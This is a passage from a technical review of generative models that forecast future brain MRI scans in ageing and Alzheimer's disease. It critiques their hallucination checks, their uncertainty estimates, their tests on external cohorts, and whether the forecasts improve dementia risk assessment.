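$$\frac{d\phi_t}{dt} = v(\phi_t), \qquad \phi_0(x) = x.$$

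The forecast takes its brightness at each point from the matching point in the baseline scan $I_A$:

$$\hat{I}_B(x) = I_A(\phi_1^{-1}(x)).$$

A smooth warp of this kind can widen a ventricle or thin the cortex, but it can't add a fold with its own grey and white matter where the baseline has none. The 4DLoG team also built a version that generates brightness directly. In the example they show, it hallucinated anatomy in a patient with Alzheimer's disease, while the warping version kept the patient's structures intact and had a higher SSIM overall (0.93 against 0.89). Part of that SSIM gap may come from compression, because the brightness version works through an autoencoder and the warping version reuses the original scan.

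The same property prevents a warp from showing anything new. If a patient has a stroke after the baseline scan, a warp can't darken the damaged tissue, because it only moves brightness values that are already there. Similarly, Puglisi and colleagues note that CounterSynth can model only structural change. A warp also keeps any artefact in the baseline scan, such as a streak caused by head movement.

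Some models warp a shared template instead of the person's scan. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated new brains this way in *Generating Novel Brain Morphology by Deforming Learned Templates*. They note that the approach may fail for people with lesions or large abnormalities, because no warp of a normal template gives the right image. Forcing the warps to be strictly smooth and reversible produced artefacts, so they instead penalised large or abrupt movements.

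Errors can also come from registration, the process of finding the warp that aligns one scan with another. 4DLoG learns from warps that a registration network computed between real scans. If that network underestimates the movement, the training examples lack real atrophy, and if it overestimates it, they contain false atrophy. The 4DLoG team expects this to matter most for people who go from healthy to diseased, since their warps may differ from those of people who remain in one group. The model also generates velocities on a grid with 32 points per side, compared with 128 for the scan, so it can't easily represent changes that differ from one narrow fold to the next.

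### Checking a warp for folds and tears

The Jacobian determinant, which gives the local change in volume, also shows whether a warp has folded the tissue. In one dimension it is just the slope of the warp. Suppose a warp moves points at 10, 11 and 12 mm to 10, 11.4 and 11.1 mm. The last two points have swapped order, so the slope between them is −0.3. In three dimensions,

$$\det J(x) = \det\left(\frac{\partial \phi_i}{\partial x_j}\right),$$

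and a negative value means that the warp has turned a small piece of tissue inside out, which can't happen in a real brain.

The 4DLoG team found negative determinants at 0.00035% of points, or about seven of the 2.1 million points in each scan. The design almost guarantees such a low count, because following a smooth velocity field can't fold tissue except through small numerical errors. The check therefore mainly confirms that the software works as intended. Counting negative values would also miss a tear, which pulls neighbouring points far apart and gives a very large positive determinant, so researchers should report the largest values as well.

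A warp can also pass the check and still be wrong. Using the unchanged baseline scan as the prediction gives a determinant of exactly 1 everywhere, so there are no folds. The 4DLoG team tested three sizes of its model, and all produced almost no negative determinants, but the determinants varied more than twice as much from point to point in the largest version as in the main one. The two versions therefore predicted different amounts of local growth and shrinkage. Only a comparison with warps between the same people's real scans could show which was more accurate.

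The check is less useful for models that generate brightness directly, because they produce no warp. Researchers would have to compute one by aligning the baseline scan with the forecast, and most registration software is designed to avoid folds in the warp. The software could return a smooth warp even if the forecast contained an extra fold of cortex, which would show up only as a mismatch remaining after the alignment.

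### What the spread of repeated forecasts can reveal

Some hallucinations change each time a model runs. Xia and colleagues mention that research on language models distinguishes arbitrary errors, which vary with the random starting point, from systematic errors, which recur and may come from flawed training data. Repeated sampling can expose arbitrary errors. According to *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026), a growing number of restoration methods generate many versions of an image and treat points that vary widely as more likely to be hallucinated.

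Puglisi and colleagues found that having BrLP average 64 versions of a predicted scan instead of 2 lowered MSE by 7% and volume errors by 3% on average. Averaging should weaken a false fold that appears in only one version, but it would also weaken a real scar that appears in only one of six versions.

The uncertainty measure comes from the compressed codes of the same 64 versions. For each number in the code, Puglisi and colleagues compute the standard deviation

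$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}(z_i - \mu)^2}{m-1}},$$

where $z_i$ is the value in version $i$, $\mu$ is the average and $m$ is the number of versions. They then average $\sigma$ over the whole code to get one uncertainty score per forecast.

This score rose with the time between the baseline scan and the forecast, as it should, and forecasts with higher scores had higher MSE and lower SSIM. All these associations were statistically significant. But the analysis of image error did not adjust for the forecast interval, and longer forecasts are likely to have both more spread and more error. The analysis therefore doesn't show that the score can identify the worse of two forecasts over the same interval.

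A more basic limit is that spread can't measure an error that all the versions share. Let $z^*$ be the code of the real follow-up scan, $\bar{z}$ the average of the $m$ versions and $\mu$ the average that the model would reach with unlimited versions. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \bar{z} - z^* \rVert^2 = \lVert \mu - z^* \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{m}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert z_i - \mu \rVert^2.$$

The first term is the error shared by all the versions, and the second comes from the spread among them. With 64 versions, the second term is only 1/64 of their variance, so most of the remaining error is usually shared. The uncertainty score reflects this shared error only if the two happen to rise together.

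In BrLP, all 64 versions can share the same error. The auxiliary model predicts the regional volumes once, and every version uses those numbers. If it predicts too much hippocampal loss, as the forecast for the 72-year-old woman did, every version will probably show a hippocampus that is too small, and the versions may agree closely. The decoder is another source of shared error. The score uses the codes before decoding, so it can't reflect a structure that the decoder invents. The score also averages 15,360 numbers, which hides local uncertainty. If the spread triples in 1% of the code, the score rises by only 2%. Puglisi and colleagues plan to extend the measure to individual points in the scan.

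They tested the score against MSE and SSIM, but not against volume errors or false structures. Researchers could easily test it on volumes with archived scans by decoding all 64 versions separately, measuring the hippocampus in each and checking where the real follow-up volume falls among them. If the versions represented the person's possible futures correctly, the real volume would be smaller or larger than all 64 in 2 of every 65 cases (about 3%). A much higher share would mean the versions vary too little or share an error.

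## Testing on patients and scanners the model has not seen

A model can pass all of these checks on people like those in its training data and still fail at a different clinic. Researchers test for this with an external cohort, a group of people from a study that was not used to build the model. In the forecasting studies that have done so, errors mostly grew, sometimes by much more than the papers' summaries suggest.

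### Why people held out of the same study are an easier test

Most teams divide one study's participants into a training group and a test group. *Diffusion-Driven Generation of Minimally Preprocessed Brain MRI* (2025) calls the test group internal test data. These people are new to the model, but they come from the same datasets as the training data. External test data come from datasets that the researchers withheld completely.

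The ADNI scans that Ravi and colleagues used for 4D-DANI-Net came from many sites and several types of scanner. But the test group met the same entry criteria as the training group, and ADNI scanned both groups under the same protocol.

Scanner make, magnet strength, receiver coils and settings affect how a scan looks, and preprocessing removes only some of the difference. 4D-DANI-Net rescales each slice to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Suppose fluid, grey matter and white matter have brightness values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 on one scanner, and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8 on another. Rescaling can only shift and stretch the values, so it can match at most two of the three tissues. The model treats falling brightness as tissue loss, so it could wrongly count the remaining difference as atrophy.

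The length of follow-up matters too, because short gaps between scans make real change hard to measure. Vidal-Piñeiro (2025) found that estimates of brain change in healthy adults were only modestly reliable over two years and became more reliable with longer follow-up. If people's yearly rates of change have a standard deviation of $\tau$, and the measurement error on each scan has a standard deviation of $s$, then the share of variation in measured change that is real, for two scans $T$ years apart, is

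$$R = \frac{\tau^2 T^2}{\tau^2 T^2 + 2s^2}.$$

If $R$ is 0.5 at two years, it is 0.2 at one year and 0.8 at four years, so a model tested on one-year gaps is judged mostly against noise that no model could predict.

Whether a cohort is external depends on the model. OASIS-3 is external for 4D-DANI-Net and AG-LDM, which Wan and colleagues trained on ADNI and ran on OASIS-3 without further training, but not for BrLP, which Puglisi and colleagues built partly on OASIS-3 scans. Some volunteers may also have joined more than one study. Researchers could look for them by matching scans on SSIM, as *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures* did to identify people across collections.

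### 4D-DANI-Net on OASIS-3

Ravi and colleagues selected OASIS-3 participants aged 60 to 85 who were healthy or had Alzheimer's disease and who had a follow-up scan at least three years after the first. They excluded scans where alignment or segmentation had failed, leaving 166 people. As on ADNI, they briefly trained the system further on each person's baseline scan. The table gives the average volume errors as a percentage of total brain volume.

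| Structure | ADNI (170 people) | OASIS-3 (166 people) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left hippocampus | 0.029 | 0.030 | 3% |
| Right hippocampus | 0.031 | 0.032 | 3% |
| Outer grey matter | 0.771 | 1.037 | 35% |
| Fluid in the ventricles | 0.257 | 0.744 | 189% |
| All grey matter | 0.829 | 1.458 | 76% |
| All white matter | 0.829 | 1.458 | 76% |

Ravi and colleagues conclude that the model generalises well, with "only slightly reduced performance on average". That is a fair description of the hippocampus but not of the other structures. The ventricular error nearly tripled, and the increase of 0.49 is more than ten times its standard error, so chance can't explain it.

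The rise also removes much of the model's apparent advantage over simpler methods. The image model's ventricular error on OASIS-3 was higher than the 0.675 that support vector regression reached on ADNI. The regression might also have done badly on OASIS-3, but the researchers did not test it there.

They attribute the decline to differences between the cohorts, such as age and length of follow-up. Longer follow-up probably explains some of it, because the brain has more time to change. But the ADNI participants' scans spanned three years on average, so if the error grows in proportion to time, tripling it would take about nine years of follow-up. The hippocampus would also have had longer to shrink, but its error barely changed.

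A no-change forecast on both cohorts would help to separate a harder test from a worse model. If $E$ is the model's average error and $E_0$ the error of the unchanged baseline scan, the model's skill is

$$1 - \frac{E}{E_0}.$$

The published figures are consistent with the model having equal skill on both datasets or negative skill on OASIS-3. If $E_0$ for the ventricles were 0.5 on ADNI and 1.45 on OASIS-3, the skill would be 0.49 on both, and the error would have tripled only because the OASIS-3 participants had changed more. If $E_0$ were 0.7 on OASIS-3, the skill there would be negative, and copying the old scan would have been a better forecast.

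Ravi and colleagues also suggest that accuracy fell most in large regions such as the cortical surface because these vary widely between people. But the error for outer grey matter rose by only about a third, much less than the error for the ventricles. Another possible cause is the super-resolution network that sharpens the final image. It was trained on ADNI scans and is the only part of the system that is not updated during the extra training on a new person's scan. If a scanner's contrast is slightly different, the network might sharpen edges in the wrong place. That would explain errors at tissue boundaries, but not why the hippocampus was unaffected.

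The blurred forecasts for people aged 60 to 62 also came from this test. Ravi and colleagues report that the youngest ADNI participant they used was 63, so the model had to extrapolate for anyone younger.

The exclusions probably make the result look better than it is. If one scan in ten failed, and the errors on those scans would have been three times the average for the rest, including them would raise the ventricular error from 0.744 to 0.89. Failures can also come from poor input scans, which a clinic would still have to deal with. The researchers removed preprocessing failures from the ADNI data as well, so neither column shows how the model would perform across all patients who had a scan.

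### BrLP on NACC

When Puglisi and colleagues tested BrLP on the 962 people from NACC, the image similarity scores stayed about the same. This is only weakly reassuring, because those scores also stayed the same in the test with the wrong diagnosis.

The hippocampal errors are more informative. These are the averages for forecasts from a single scan, as a percentage of total brain volume:

| Test data | Healthy people | People with Alzheimer's disease |
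|---|---|---|
| BrLP's own test set | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| NACC | 0.021 | 0.036 |

The error was 24% larger on NACC for healthy people and 16% larger for patients. In a brain of 1,100 mL, the patients' error on NACC is about 0.4 mL, which is more than the hippocampus typically loses in two years.

An average over the whole cohort can hide this kind of decline. If half the people in the first test set had Alzheimer's disease and the rest were healthy, BrLP's average error there would be 0.024. If only a tenth of the NACC group had the disease, the average there would be 0.0225. The model would seem to do better on new people even though it did worse on both patients and healthy people. A cohort's average error therefore means little without its mix of diagnoses. The lower errors that Farki and colleagues found on AIBL are uncertain for a similar reason.

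Puglisi and colleagues infer from the larger errors in patients that BrLP underestimates how fast the disease progresses. The errors alone don't prove this, because absolute errors don't show whether the model predicted too much change or too little. Patients also change more and vary more than healthy people, so almost any forecast will be less accurate for them. But BrLP's weak response to the swapped diagnosis also suggests that it underestimates progression. Reporting the average signed error for each diagnosis would settle the question.

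Underestimation matters most for risk assessment because it affects the people the assessment is meant to find. At the rates given earlier, a typical patient's hippocampi lose about 17% in four years and a healthy person's lose 5.5%. Suppose a clinic flags anyone whose forecast loss exceeds 10%. If the model predicts only half of each patient's loss, the typical patient's forecast is 8.7% and the clinic misses them.

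A lower threshold would help if the model underestimated everyone's loss by the same factor, because people would stay in the same order. It helps less if the model underestimates loss only in patients. The gap between patients and healthy people then falls from about 12 percentage points to 3, while the random errors stay the same size. If the forecasts in each group have a standard deviation of 5 points, a randomly chosen patient would have a larger forecast loss than a randomly chosen healthy person 95% of the time with the full gap, but 67% of the time with the reduced one.

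### The Baltimore pilot

In the 2025 pilot *A technical assessment of latent diffusion for Alzheimer's disease progression*, Elyssa McMaster and colleagues at Vanderbilt University tested BrLP on an external dataset, the Baltimore Longitudinal Study of Aging, a long-running US study that follows volunteers as they grow older. Their measures include mean squared error, a similarity index and mean absolute error. They note that randomness in generative models makes it hard to validate the output or to judge how well the models perform across datasets.

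Puglisi, Alexander and Ravì report in *Enhancing Spatiotemporal Disease Progression Models via Latent Diffusion and Prior Knowledge*, the guide to BrLP's code, that the pilot replicated their results. The pilot usefully shows that another laboratory could run the model on its own data, but it is only a partly independent check because Puglisi and Ravì also co-wrote it. Repeating BrLP's SSIM of 0.91 would add little anyway, because that score is so insensitive to diagnosis. For risk assessment, the most important Baltimore result would be the volume error in people who later developed dementia.

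### BrainPath on healthy people in NACC

*BrainPath* tests its model on a larger external group, but only on healthy people. The researchers trained it on 382 ADNI participants and tested it on 100 others and on 582 people from NACC. FastSurfer measured the volumes, and the errors in the last two rows are percentages of each structure's own volume, so they can't be compared with the errors for BrLP or 4D-DANI-Net.

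| Measure | ADNI | NACC |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.991 | 0.978 |
| MSE (× 10⁻⁴) | 0.83 | 3.96 |
| PSNR | 41.5 dB | 37.1 dB |
| Error in the age difference shown | 0.57 years | 0.74 years |
| Volume error, 18 structures below the cortex | 3.4% | 6.3% |
| Volume error, 31 regions of the cortex | 4.3% | 5.0% |

The team calls the gap between the cohorts slight. The SSIM is consistent with that, but the MSE was almost five times as high on NACC. The error for structures below the cortex nearly doubled to 6.3%, which is more than the hippocampus of a healthy older person typically shrinks in four years.

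The researchers suggest two reasons for the drop on NACC. The NACC group had a wider age range and included younger people than the model had seen, and some NACC scans still contained bits of skull after preprocessing. The researchers kept those scans in the test, so their result is closer to what a clinic would get than if they had removed them. The time between scans was probably also longer in NACC, averaging about 3.6 years compared with 2.7 in ADNI, based on figures from another of the team's tests. IdenBAT, a rival model, also did worse on NACC, with an MSE 3.3 times as high, so part of the drop is probably because NACC is a harder test.

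The team also reports an intraclass correlation between real and forecast volumes of 0.94 on ADNI and 0.90 on NACC. These correlations mostly reflect differences in size between people, so comparing them with FastSurfer's own reliability of about 0.92 doesn't support the team's conclusion that the remaining errors are smaller than the software can measure. If hippocampal volume had a standard deviation of 0.8 mL and everyone lost 0.2 mL between scans, using the unchanged baseline scan as the forecast would score above 0.95 without predicting any loss.

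A more serious limit is that the researchers included only people whom doctors had judged cognitively normal at every visit. This excluded anyone who started out healthy and later developed memory problems, the people a risk forecast most needs to identify. The selection also depends on later diagnoses, which nobody has on the day of the baseline scan. BrainPath's result on NACC is evidence that it can forecast healthy ageing in a new cohort, but not that it can forecast Alzheimer's disease.

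### Hospital scans, other diseases and under-represented groups

The scans in ADNI, OASIS-3, NACC and the Baltimore study all come from research volunteers. No one appears to have published a test of 4D-DANI-Net, BrLP or BrainPath on routine hospital scans. Hospitals often skip some types of scan to save time, and patients' movement spoils others. Converting another type of scan into a T1-weighted one could replace a missing or spoiled scan, but it inflated the measured brain volumes in Riedel and colleagues' study.

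Research datasets also tend to be cleaner than hospital archives. For *Diffusion-Driven Generation of Minimally Preprocessed Brain MRI*, raters removed scans with too many lesions, too much noise or too much movement. An older patient with several small strokes might not appear in such a dataset. A fair hospital test would take every eligible patient in order of arrival and count failed forecasts as failures instead of dropping them.

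Tests on other dementias also seem to be missing, and the models' inputs are poorly suited to them. Ravi and colleagues encode diagnosis as a number from 0 to 3, for healthy, memory complaints, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease. The scale has no value for frontotemporal dementia. If a doctor entered 3 for a patient with that disease, the model would forecast Alzheimer's atrophy, and the forecast might look entirely convincing.

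The evidence on ethnic and social groups is just as thin. None of these three models has a published breakdown of errors by ethnic group. A good result on NACC can't replace one, because the NACC sample is unrepresentative. *BrainPath* acknowledges that training mainly on older adults from ADNI may limit how well the model works in diverse populations.

The problem could be worse for models that learn the course of ageing from a group. *Synthesizing Individualized Aging Brains in Health and Disease with Generative Models* (2025) learns population-level trajectories and warps a person's scan to follow them. The paper reports that testing on an external dataset supports the method's generalisability. But the warp preserves only the person's anatomy, and the pace and pattern of change come from the training group. If another population ages differently, the forecast will be wrong, and checks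 of anatomy will not detect the error.

Such differences are hard to detect in small subgroups. In the OASIS-3 test of 4D-DANI-Net, the error for the left hippocampus averaged 0.030, with a standard deviation of 0.029. If 25 of the 166 people belonged to a minority group, the 95% confidence interval for their average error would extend about 0.011 on either side, more than a third of the error itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting an error one-fifth higher in one group than in another, researchers would need about 370 people in each. ADNI's current phase, with its broader recruitment, could provide enough participants, but only once they have had follow-up scans.

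## Whether a generated scan improves risk assessment

Even a forecast that is accurate in new patients may not change a doctor's decision. The last kind of check therefore uses the generated scan for a task, such as choosing trial participants or predicting dementia, and compares it with simpler methods for the same task. Few researchers have run this comparison on forecast brain scans, and in the clearest example a regression that generates no image did better.

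Simple rivals matter because a forecast contains no new measurement of the patient. The generator makes the forecast $\hat{x}$ from the baseline scan $x$, other baseline data $c$ and random noise. If $Y$ is the outcome, such as dementia within four years, then

$$I(Y; \hat{x}) \le I(Y; x, c),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. An ideal risk model working directly from the baseline data would therefore do at least as well as one working from the forecast. Real doctors and real software are not ideal, so an image can still help by making a faint pattern easier to see. The physicians who diagnosed dementia from simulated PET scans, for example, did better than the neuroradiologists who read the MRI scans behind them. Whether a forecast helps in this way is a matter for experiment.

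### Choosing fast decliners for a trial

Puglisi and colleagues tested whether BrLP could identify the people whose hippocampi would shrink fastest. They included everyone in their test data who had a scan two years after the first, which gave 154 people from their own test set and 165 from NACC. They ranked these people by the share of hippocampal volume each had actually lost.

BrLP generated a scan of each person's brain two years ahead, and software measured the hippocampus in it. For comparison, a regression predicted hippocampal volume at two years from age, sex, diagnosis and baseline volumes. The people with the largest predicted loss under each method were then selected for hypothetical trials of 50 to 100 participants. Each method's score was the overlap between its selection and the same number of people who actually declined fastest, averaged over the trial sizes.

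| Gain over random choice | Own test set | NACC | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, no image | 25.65% | 18.83% | 6.82 |
| BrLP | 20.45% | 15.28% | 5.17 |

The regression is BrLP's own auxiliary model for single scans, so BrLP had the regression's output among its inputs. Its ranking was still worse than the regression's after it used that output to generate an image and the software measured the image. Generation, decoding and segmentation each add some error, and the real differences between people over two years are small.

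Puglisi and colleagues reply that BrLP lost less accuracy on the new data, which suggests to them that it may generalise better. BrLP's absolute drop was smaller, but it also started with a smaller advantage. The regression lost 27% of its original advantage and BrLP lost 25%, which is practically the same. A small drop alone doesn't show that a method is useful, since choosing people at random would produce no drop. A trial organiser would want the method that finds more fast decliners on the new data, and that was still the regression.

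But the test is too small to show that BrLP is worse. If the gains are percentage points, the two methods differ by about four people in a trial of 75 on the first dataset and about three on NACC. If they are relative gains, the difference is even smaller. Puglisi and colleagues report no significance test for this difference.

The gains over random choice may also overstate the benefit of both methods. When a trial picks 100 of 154 people, 65% of the 154 count as "fast" decliners. The researchers included everyone with a two-year scan, apparently whatever their diagnosis, so a method could beat random choice by picking patients over healthy people, whom a trial for patients would already have excluded. BrLP's forecasts also use the diagnosis from each person's last visit, which a recruiter would not have.

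Regression is also well suited to predicting hippocampal loss, because the outcome is a single number. A generated image might be more useful when the pattern of loss matters, for instance in finding patients whose cortex will thin while the hippocampus is spared. The fair comparison there would be a regression on the volumes of all the brain's regions.

### Diagnosing the forecast

*Progression as Latent Drift* (July 2026) tests whether a classifier can diagnose Alzheimer's disease from forecast scans. Feng and colleagues trained the classifier on real scans, where it was right more than 91% of the time. They then froze it, ran it on the forecasts and compared its output with each person's real diagnosis at the forecast date. None of the classifier's training patients were in the test.

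The published precision and recall imply that 537 of the 1,140 follow-up scans came from people with Alzheimer's disease and 603 did not, which makes it possible to work out the number of each kind of error:

| Model | Accuracy | Alzheimer's cases missed (of 537) | False alarms (of 603) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Drift | 88.3% | 71 | 62 |
| NeuroAR | 83.9% | 124 | 59 |
| BrLP | 82.8% | 136 | 60 |
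| CycleGAN | 79.4% | 176 | 59 |
| I2I-DiT | 72.4% | 276 | 39 |

Latent Drift outperforms BrLP only because the classifier misses fewer patients when it uses Latent Drift's forecasts. This fits the suspicion that BrLP underestimates progression, but blur or other flaws in the generated images could also cause a classifier trained only on real scans to miss patients.

The missing control is the same classifier run on the baseline scan. No pair was more than 48 months apart, and most people probably had the same diagnosis at both dates. Suppose the classifier is right about a person's current diagnosis 91% of the time, and that a share $s$ of the pairs changed between the two classes. Its accuracy on the unchanged baseline scan would be

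$$0.91(1 - s) + 0.09s.$$

If 10% of the pairs changed, the baseline scan would score 82.8%, the same as BrLP. If 3% changed, it would score 88.5%, slightly better than Latent Drift. Its real score could well be higher than the formula gives, because people about to develop dementia often have abnormal scans already, and a classifier that called those scans diseased would be counted as correct. The paper doesn't report how many pairs changed or include the baseline control in its main results or appendix.

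The appendix reports a related test on scans from Latent Drift's first stage, which rebuilds the real follow-up scan from the baseline scan's code and a rounded version of the real change. The classifier was right on 87.98% of these rebuilt scans, slightly less than on the forecasts, even though the rebuilt scans showed the change more accurately (a difference SSIM of 0.854 against 0.821). The classifier therefore probably relies mostly on anatomy that was already visible at baseline.

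Some of Latent Drift's lead may also come from tuning. Feng and colleagues compared five settings for the rounding step, and accuracy on the forecasts ranged from 82.5% to 88.2%, a wider gap than Latent Drift's lead over BrLP. They chose the setting with the best diagnostic scores. Its scores in that comparison are almost identical to those in the main results, so they seem to have chosen it using the test pairs.

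A test of risk assessment would take people without dementia at baseline and check whether the forecast separates those who later develop it from those who don't. Checking whether a classifier recognises existing disease in a forecast does not test this.

### A test that includes the baseline scan

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion with a Linguistic Compass*, ran that harder test and included the missing control. Their model, MCI-Diff, takes one scan of a person with mild cognitive impairment and generates features, rather than images, of the person's scans over the next 36 months. At each step, a language model fine-tuned to estimate brain measurements from the features picks the most plausible of several candidates. A classifier then predicts whether the person will progress to Alzheimer's disease.

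They trained on an early phase of ADNI and tested on a later one, with 38 people who progressed and 239 who stayed stable. The counts follow from the published rates:

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | Progressors found (of 38) | False alarms (of 239) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline scan only | 80.9% | 20 | 35 |
| Real scans, up to 36 months | 89.9% | 34 | 24 |
| Baseline scan and generated features | 95.0% | 36 | 12 |
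| None (always answer "stable") | 86.3% | 0 | 0 |

The generated features beat the real follow-up scans, which should not happen if both classifiers make good use of their inputs. The real scans include the baseline scan and show up to three years of actual change, while the generated features come from the baseline scan alone. This weakens what otherwise looks like the best evidence that generating future scans helps.

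One harmless explanation for the gain is that the real series had gaps, whereas MCI-Diff learned to fill gaps and so had more complete sequences to train on. In that case the gain comes from better training, and a better classifier might get it directly from the baseline scan. A more worrying explanation involves the language model, which picks the candidate closest to what Tang and colleagues call "expected values" and raised accuracy from 87.0% to 95.0%. If those values depended in any way on whether the person later progressed, the test would be circular.

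The baseline control is also weak. It found only 20 of 38 progressors and was less accurate overall than always answering "stable". MPS-FFA, another single-scan model that Tang and colleagues tested, found 31 of the 38. A generated future scan should have to beat the best available reading of the baseline scan.

Real follow-up scans carry extra information, so waiting for one is another alternative to generating one. *Longitudinal Boundary Sharpness Coefficient Slopes Predict Time to Alzheimer's Disease Conversion* (2026) measured how sharp the border between grey and white matter looked in 1,824 scans of 450 ADNI participants, of whom 95 progressed to Alzheimer's disease. The yearly rate at which the border blurred predicted progression much better than its sharpness on a single baseline scan. However, a doctor has to wait a year or more for a second scan to compare.

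### Synthetic scans tested against later dementia

Two studies that did not forecast future scans come closer to testing risk assessment, because they followed people until some developed dementia. Both used synthetic images of the brain's present state, made from a different kind of scan.

In *Improved Dementia Prediction in Cerebral Small Vessel Disease*, Chen, Tozer and colleagues (2024) studied damage to the brain's small blood vessels, the most common cause of vascular dementia. Diffusion MRI, which measures how freely water moves through tissue, shows this damage well, but it takes longer than a routine scan and many clinics don't offer it. The researchers trained an adversarial network on scans from 4,998 people in the UK Biobank to produce diffusion maps from T1-weighted scans. They then tested whether the maps predicted dementia in two other groups, SCANS (120 people followed for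 5 years) and RUN DMC (502 people followed for 14 years).

The score is the c-index, which measures how often the one of two people with the higher predicted risk develops dementia first. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | SCANS | RUN DMC |
|---|---|---|
| Real diffusion map | 0.822 | 0.816 |
| Synthetic diffusion map | 0.821 | 0.812 |
| Brain volume | 0.709 | 0.739 |
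| Volume of visible white matter damage | 0.534 | 0.710 |
| Synthetic map, age and other demographic facts | 0.828 | 0.845 |
| Synthetic map and three cognitive scores | 0.903 | 0.858 |

The synthetic map was nearly as good as the real one, so the T1-weighted scan must already have contained most of the relevant information. The network may have extracted something fairly simple. The measure was the median diffusion value over the whole brain, including the fluid around it and in the ventricles. Water moves most freely in fluid, so this median probably rises as the brain shrinks. The comparison measure, brain volume, counted the ventricles as part of the brain and so did not reflect their widening. A simple ratio of fluid to tissue from the T1-weighted scan would have been a stronger comparison.

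The last two rows show how much cognitive tests add to the map, but a clinic already has the test scores and wants to know how much the map adds to them.

*Generating synthetic tau-PET scans in Alzheimer's disease* (Karlsson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that generates images of tau, a protein whose build-up in the brain closely tracks Alzheimer's symptoms. A real tau scan is expensive and exposes the patient to radiation. The network instead uses an MRI scan, the person's age and, if available, a blood test for a form of tau called p-tau217. The researchers built and tested it on data from 5,191 people in 13 studies.

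For the outcome test, the researchers made synthetic tau scans for 358 people with normal cognition who had never had a real one, and followed them for an average of 6.5 years. They grouped people by whether they had amyloid (the other protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease) and by whether tau appeared only in the medial temporal lobe, an early stage, or had reached the outer cortex. The hazard ratio is a group's rate of new dementia divided by the rate in people with neither protein.

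| Stage, in people with amyloid | Real tau scans (earlier study) | Synthetic tau scans | Blood test and cortical thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6.2 | 12 | 17.9 |
| Late | 41 | 45 | 16.6 |

The last column shows a simpler method for comparison, which classifies a raised blood test as early tau and a raised blood test with a thin cortex as late tau. It identified people at high risk but, unlike the synthetic scans, could not separate the two stages. This is an unusually good design because it tests whether the image adds anything to the data used to generate it.

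The evidence that synthetic scans improve risk assessment is still modest. Their 95% intervals for early tau (5.2 to 28) and late tau (19 to 110) overlap. The comparison method used cut-offs, which discard information, so a model combining the exact blood level, cortical thickness and age might have separated the stages too. The synthetic scans also depended on the blood test. When Karlsson and colleagues left it out, no cognitively normal person with amyloid had late-stage tau on the synthetic scan, and the analysis failed. They note that the inputs may limit any such model, since the shrinkage visible on MRI comes after the tau.

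Neither study shows that a forecast can predict risk. Synthetic diffusion maps and tau scans depict the brain's current state, so researchers can check them against a real scan taken at about the same time. A forecast also has to predict how fast the disease will progress. But the study design would be easy to adapt to forecasts. Researchers could generate four-year forecasts from archived baseline scans of people without dementia, measure the predicted volumes, and check whether they predict a dementia diagnosis better than the baseline volumes do.

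### Turning a forecast into a risk figure

A patient who asks about her risk of dementia needs a probability, and a generated scan doesn't come with one. A risk estimate is calibrated if it matches what happens: of all the people told that their risk is 20%, about 20 in 100 should develop dementia. In symbols, for every predicted risk $p$,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat{p} = p) = p.$$

A model can rank people correctly and still be badly calibrated. If it predicts twice the true risk for everyone, the ranking and the c-index don't change, but the patients are misinformed.

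Counting simulated futures is an unreliable way to estimate a person's risk. If 16 of BrLP's 64 runs for one person showed severe atrophy, the count would give a risk of 25%. Because all 64 runs share the same predicted volumes, such estimates would tend to fall too close to 0 or 100%. Atrophy is also only loosely tied to symptoms. A safer method is to fit a risk model to archived cases with known outcomes, using the forecast as one input.

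The risk figure also depends on how common the outcome is. In *Hippocampal Atrophy Patterns Across the Alzheimer's Disease Spectrum* (2026), 7% of people with mild cognitive impairment progressed to Alzheimer's disease. A model based on hippocampal volume flagged 70% of them, but only 9.7% of the people it flagged progressed. These figures imply it also flagged about half of the people who stayed stable. A clinic that offers treatment only when the risk exceeds 10% would not offer it based on that flag alone.

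In *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026), by contrast, 240 of 741 people with the same diagnosis (32%) progressed. If the hippocampal model had the same sensitivity and specificity there, 41% of the people it flagged would progress. A flagged person's risk would be 10% in one group and 41% in the other, so a clinic has to recalibrate any risk model to its own patients.

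That second study uses conformal prediction to attach guarantees to its risk estimates, and the method would also suit forecast scans. Researchers make forecasts for people who were not in the training data and whose outcomes are known, then record how wrong each forecast was. They add a margin to each new forecast that would have covered, for example, 90% of those errors. Suppose 90% of the earlier forecasts of hippocampal volume were within 0.8 mL of the real volume. The 72-year-old woman's forecast of 5.0 mL would become a range of 4.2 to 5.8 mL, which includes her real volume of 5.7 mL.

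The guarantee holds only if new patients resemble the ones used to set the margin, and it applies only on average across patients. Coverage could be 95% for patients with typical atrophy and 60% for those whose hippocampus is spared. A range this wide would also show that the forecast gives little information about the patient's rate of loss, because it runs from almost no shrinkage to the loss of a third of the hippocampus.

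### Added value over age, cognition and blood tests

A memory clinic already has a good deal of information before anyone generates a scan. Among the 741 people in *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, those who later progressed had worse baseline scores on ADAS-Cog13, a test of memory and thinking on which higher is worse. They scored 19.8, compared with 14.1 for the others, a difference of 0.97 standard deviations. Their hippocampi were also smaller at baseline, at 6.3 mL against 7.1 mL, a difference of 0.79 standard deviations. The cognitive test therefore separated the two groups somewhat better than hippocampal volume did.

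*Hippocampal Atrophy Patterns* found the reverse. Age, sex, education, a short cognitive test and a genetic risk factor together predicted progression no better than chance, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.505, where 0.5 is guessing. Hippocampal volume had an AUC of 0.662. But these are averages over five rounds of testing, and the scores varied by more than 0.2 between rounds, probably because so few people progressed. The result from the larger group is therefore more reliable.

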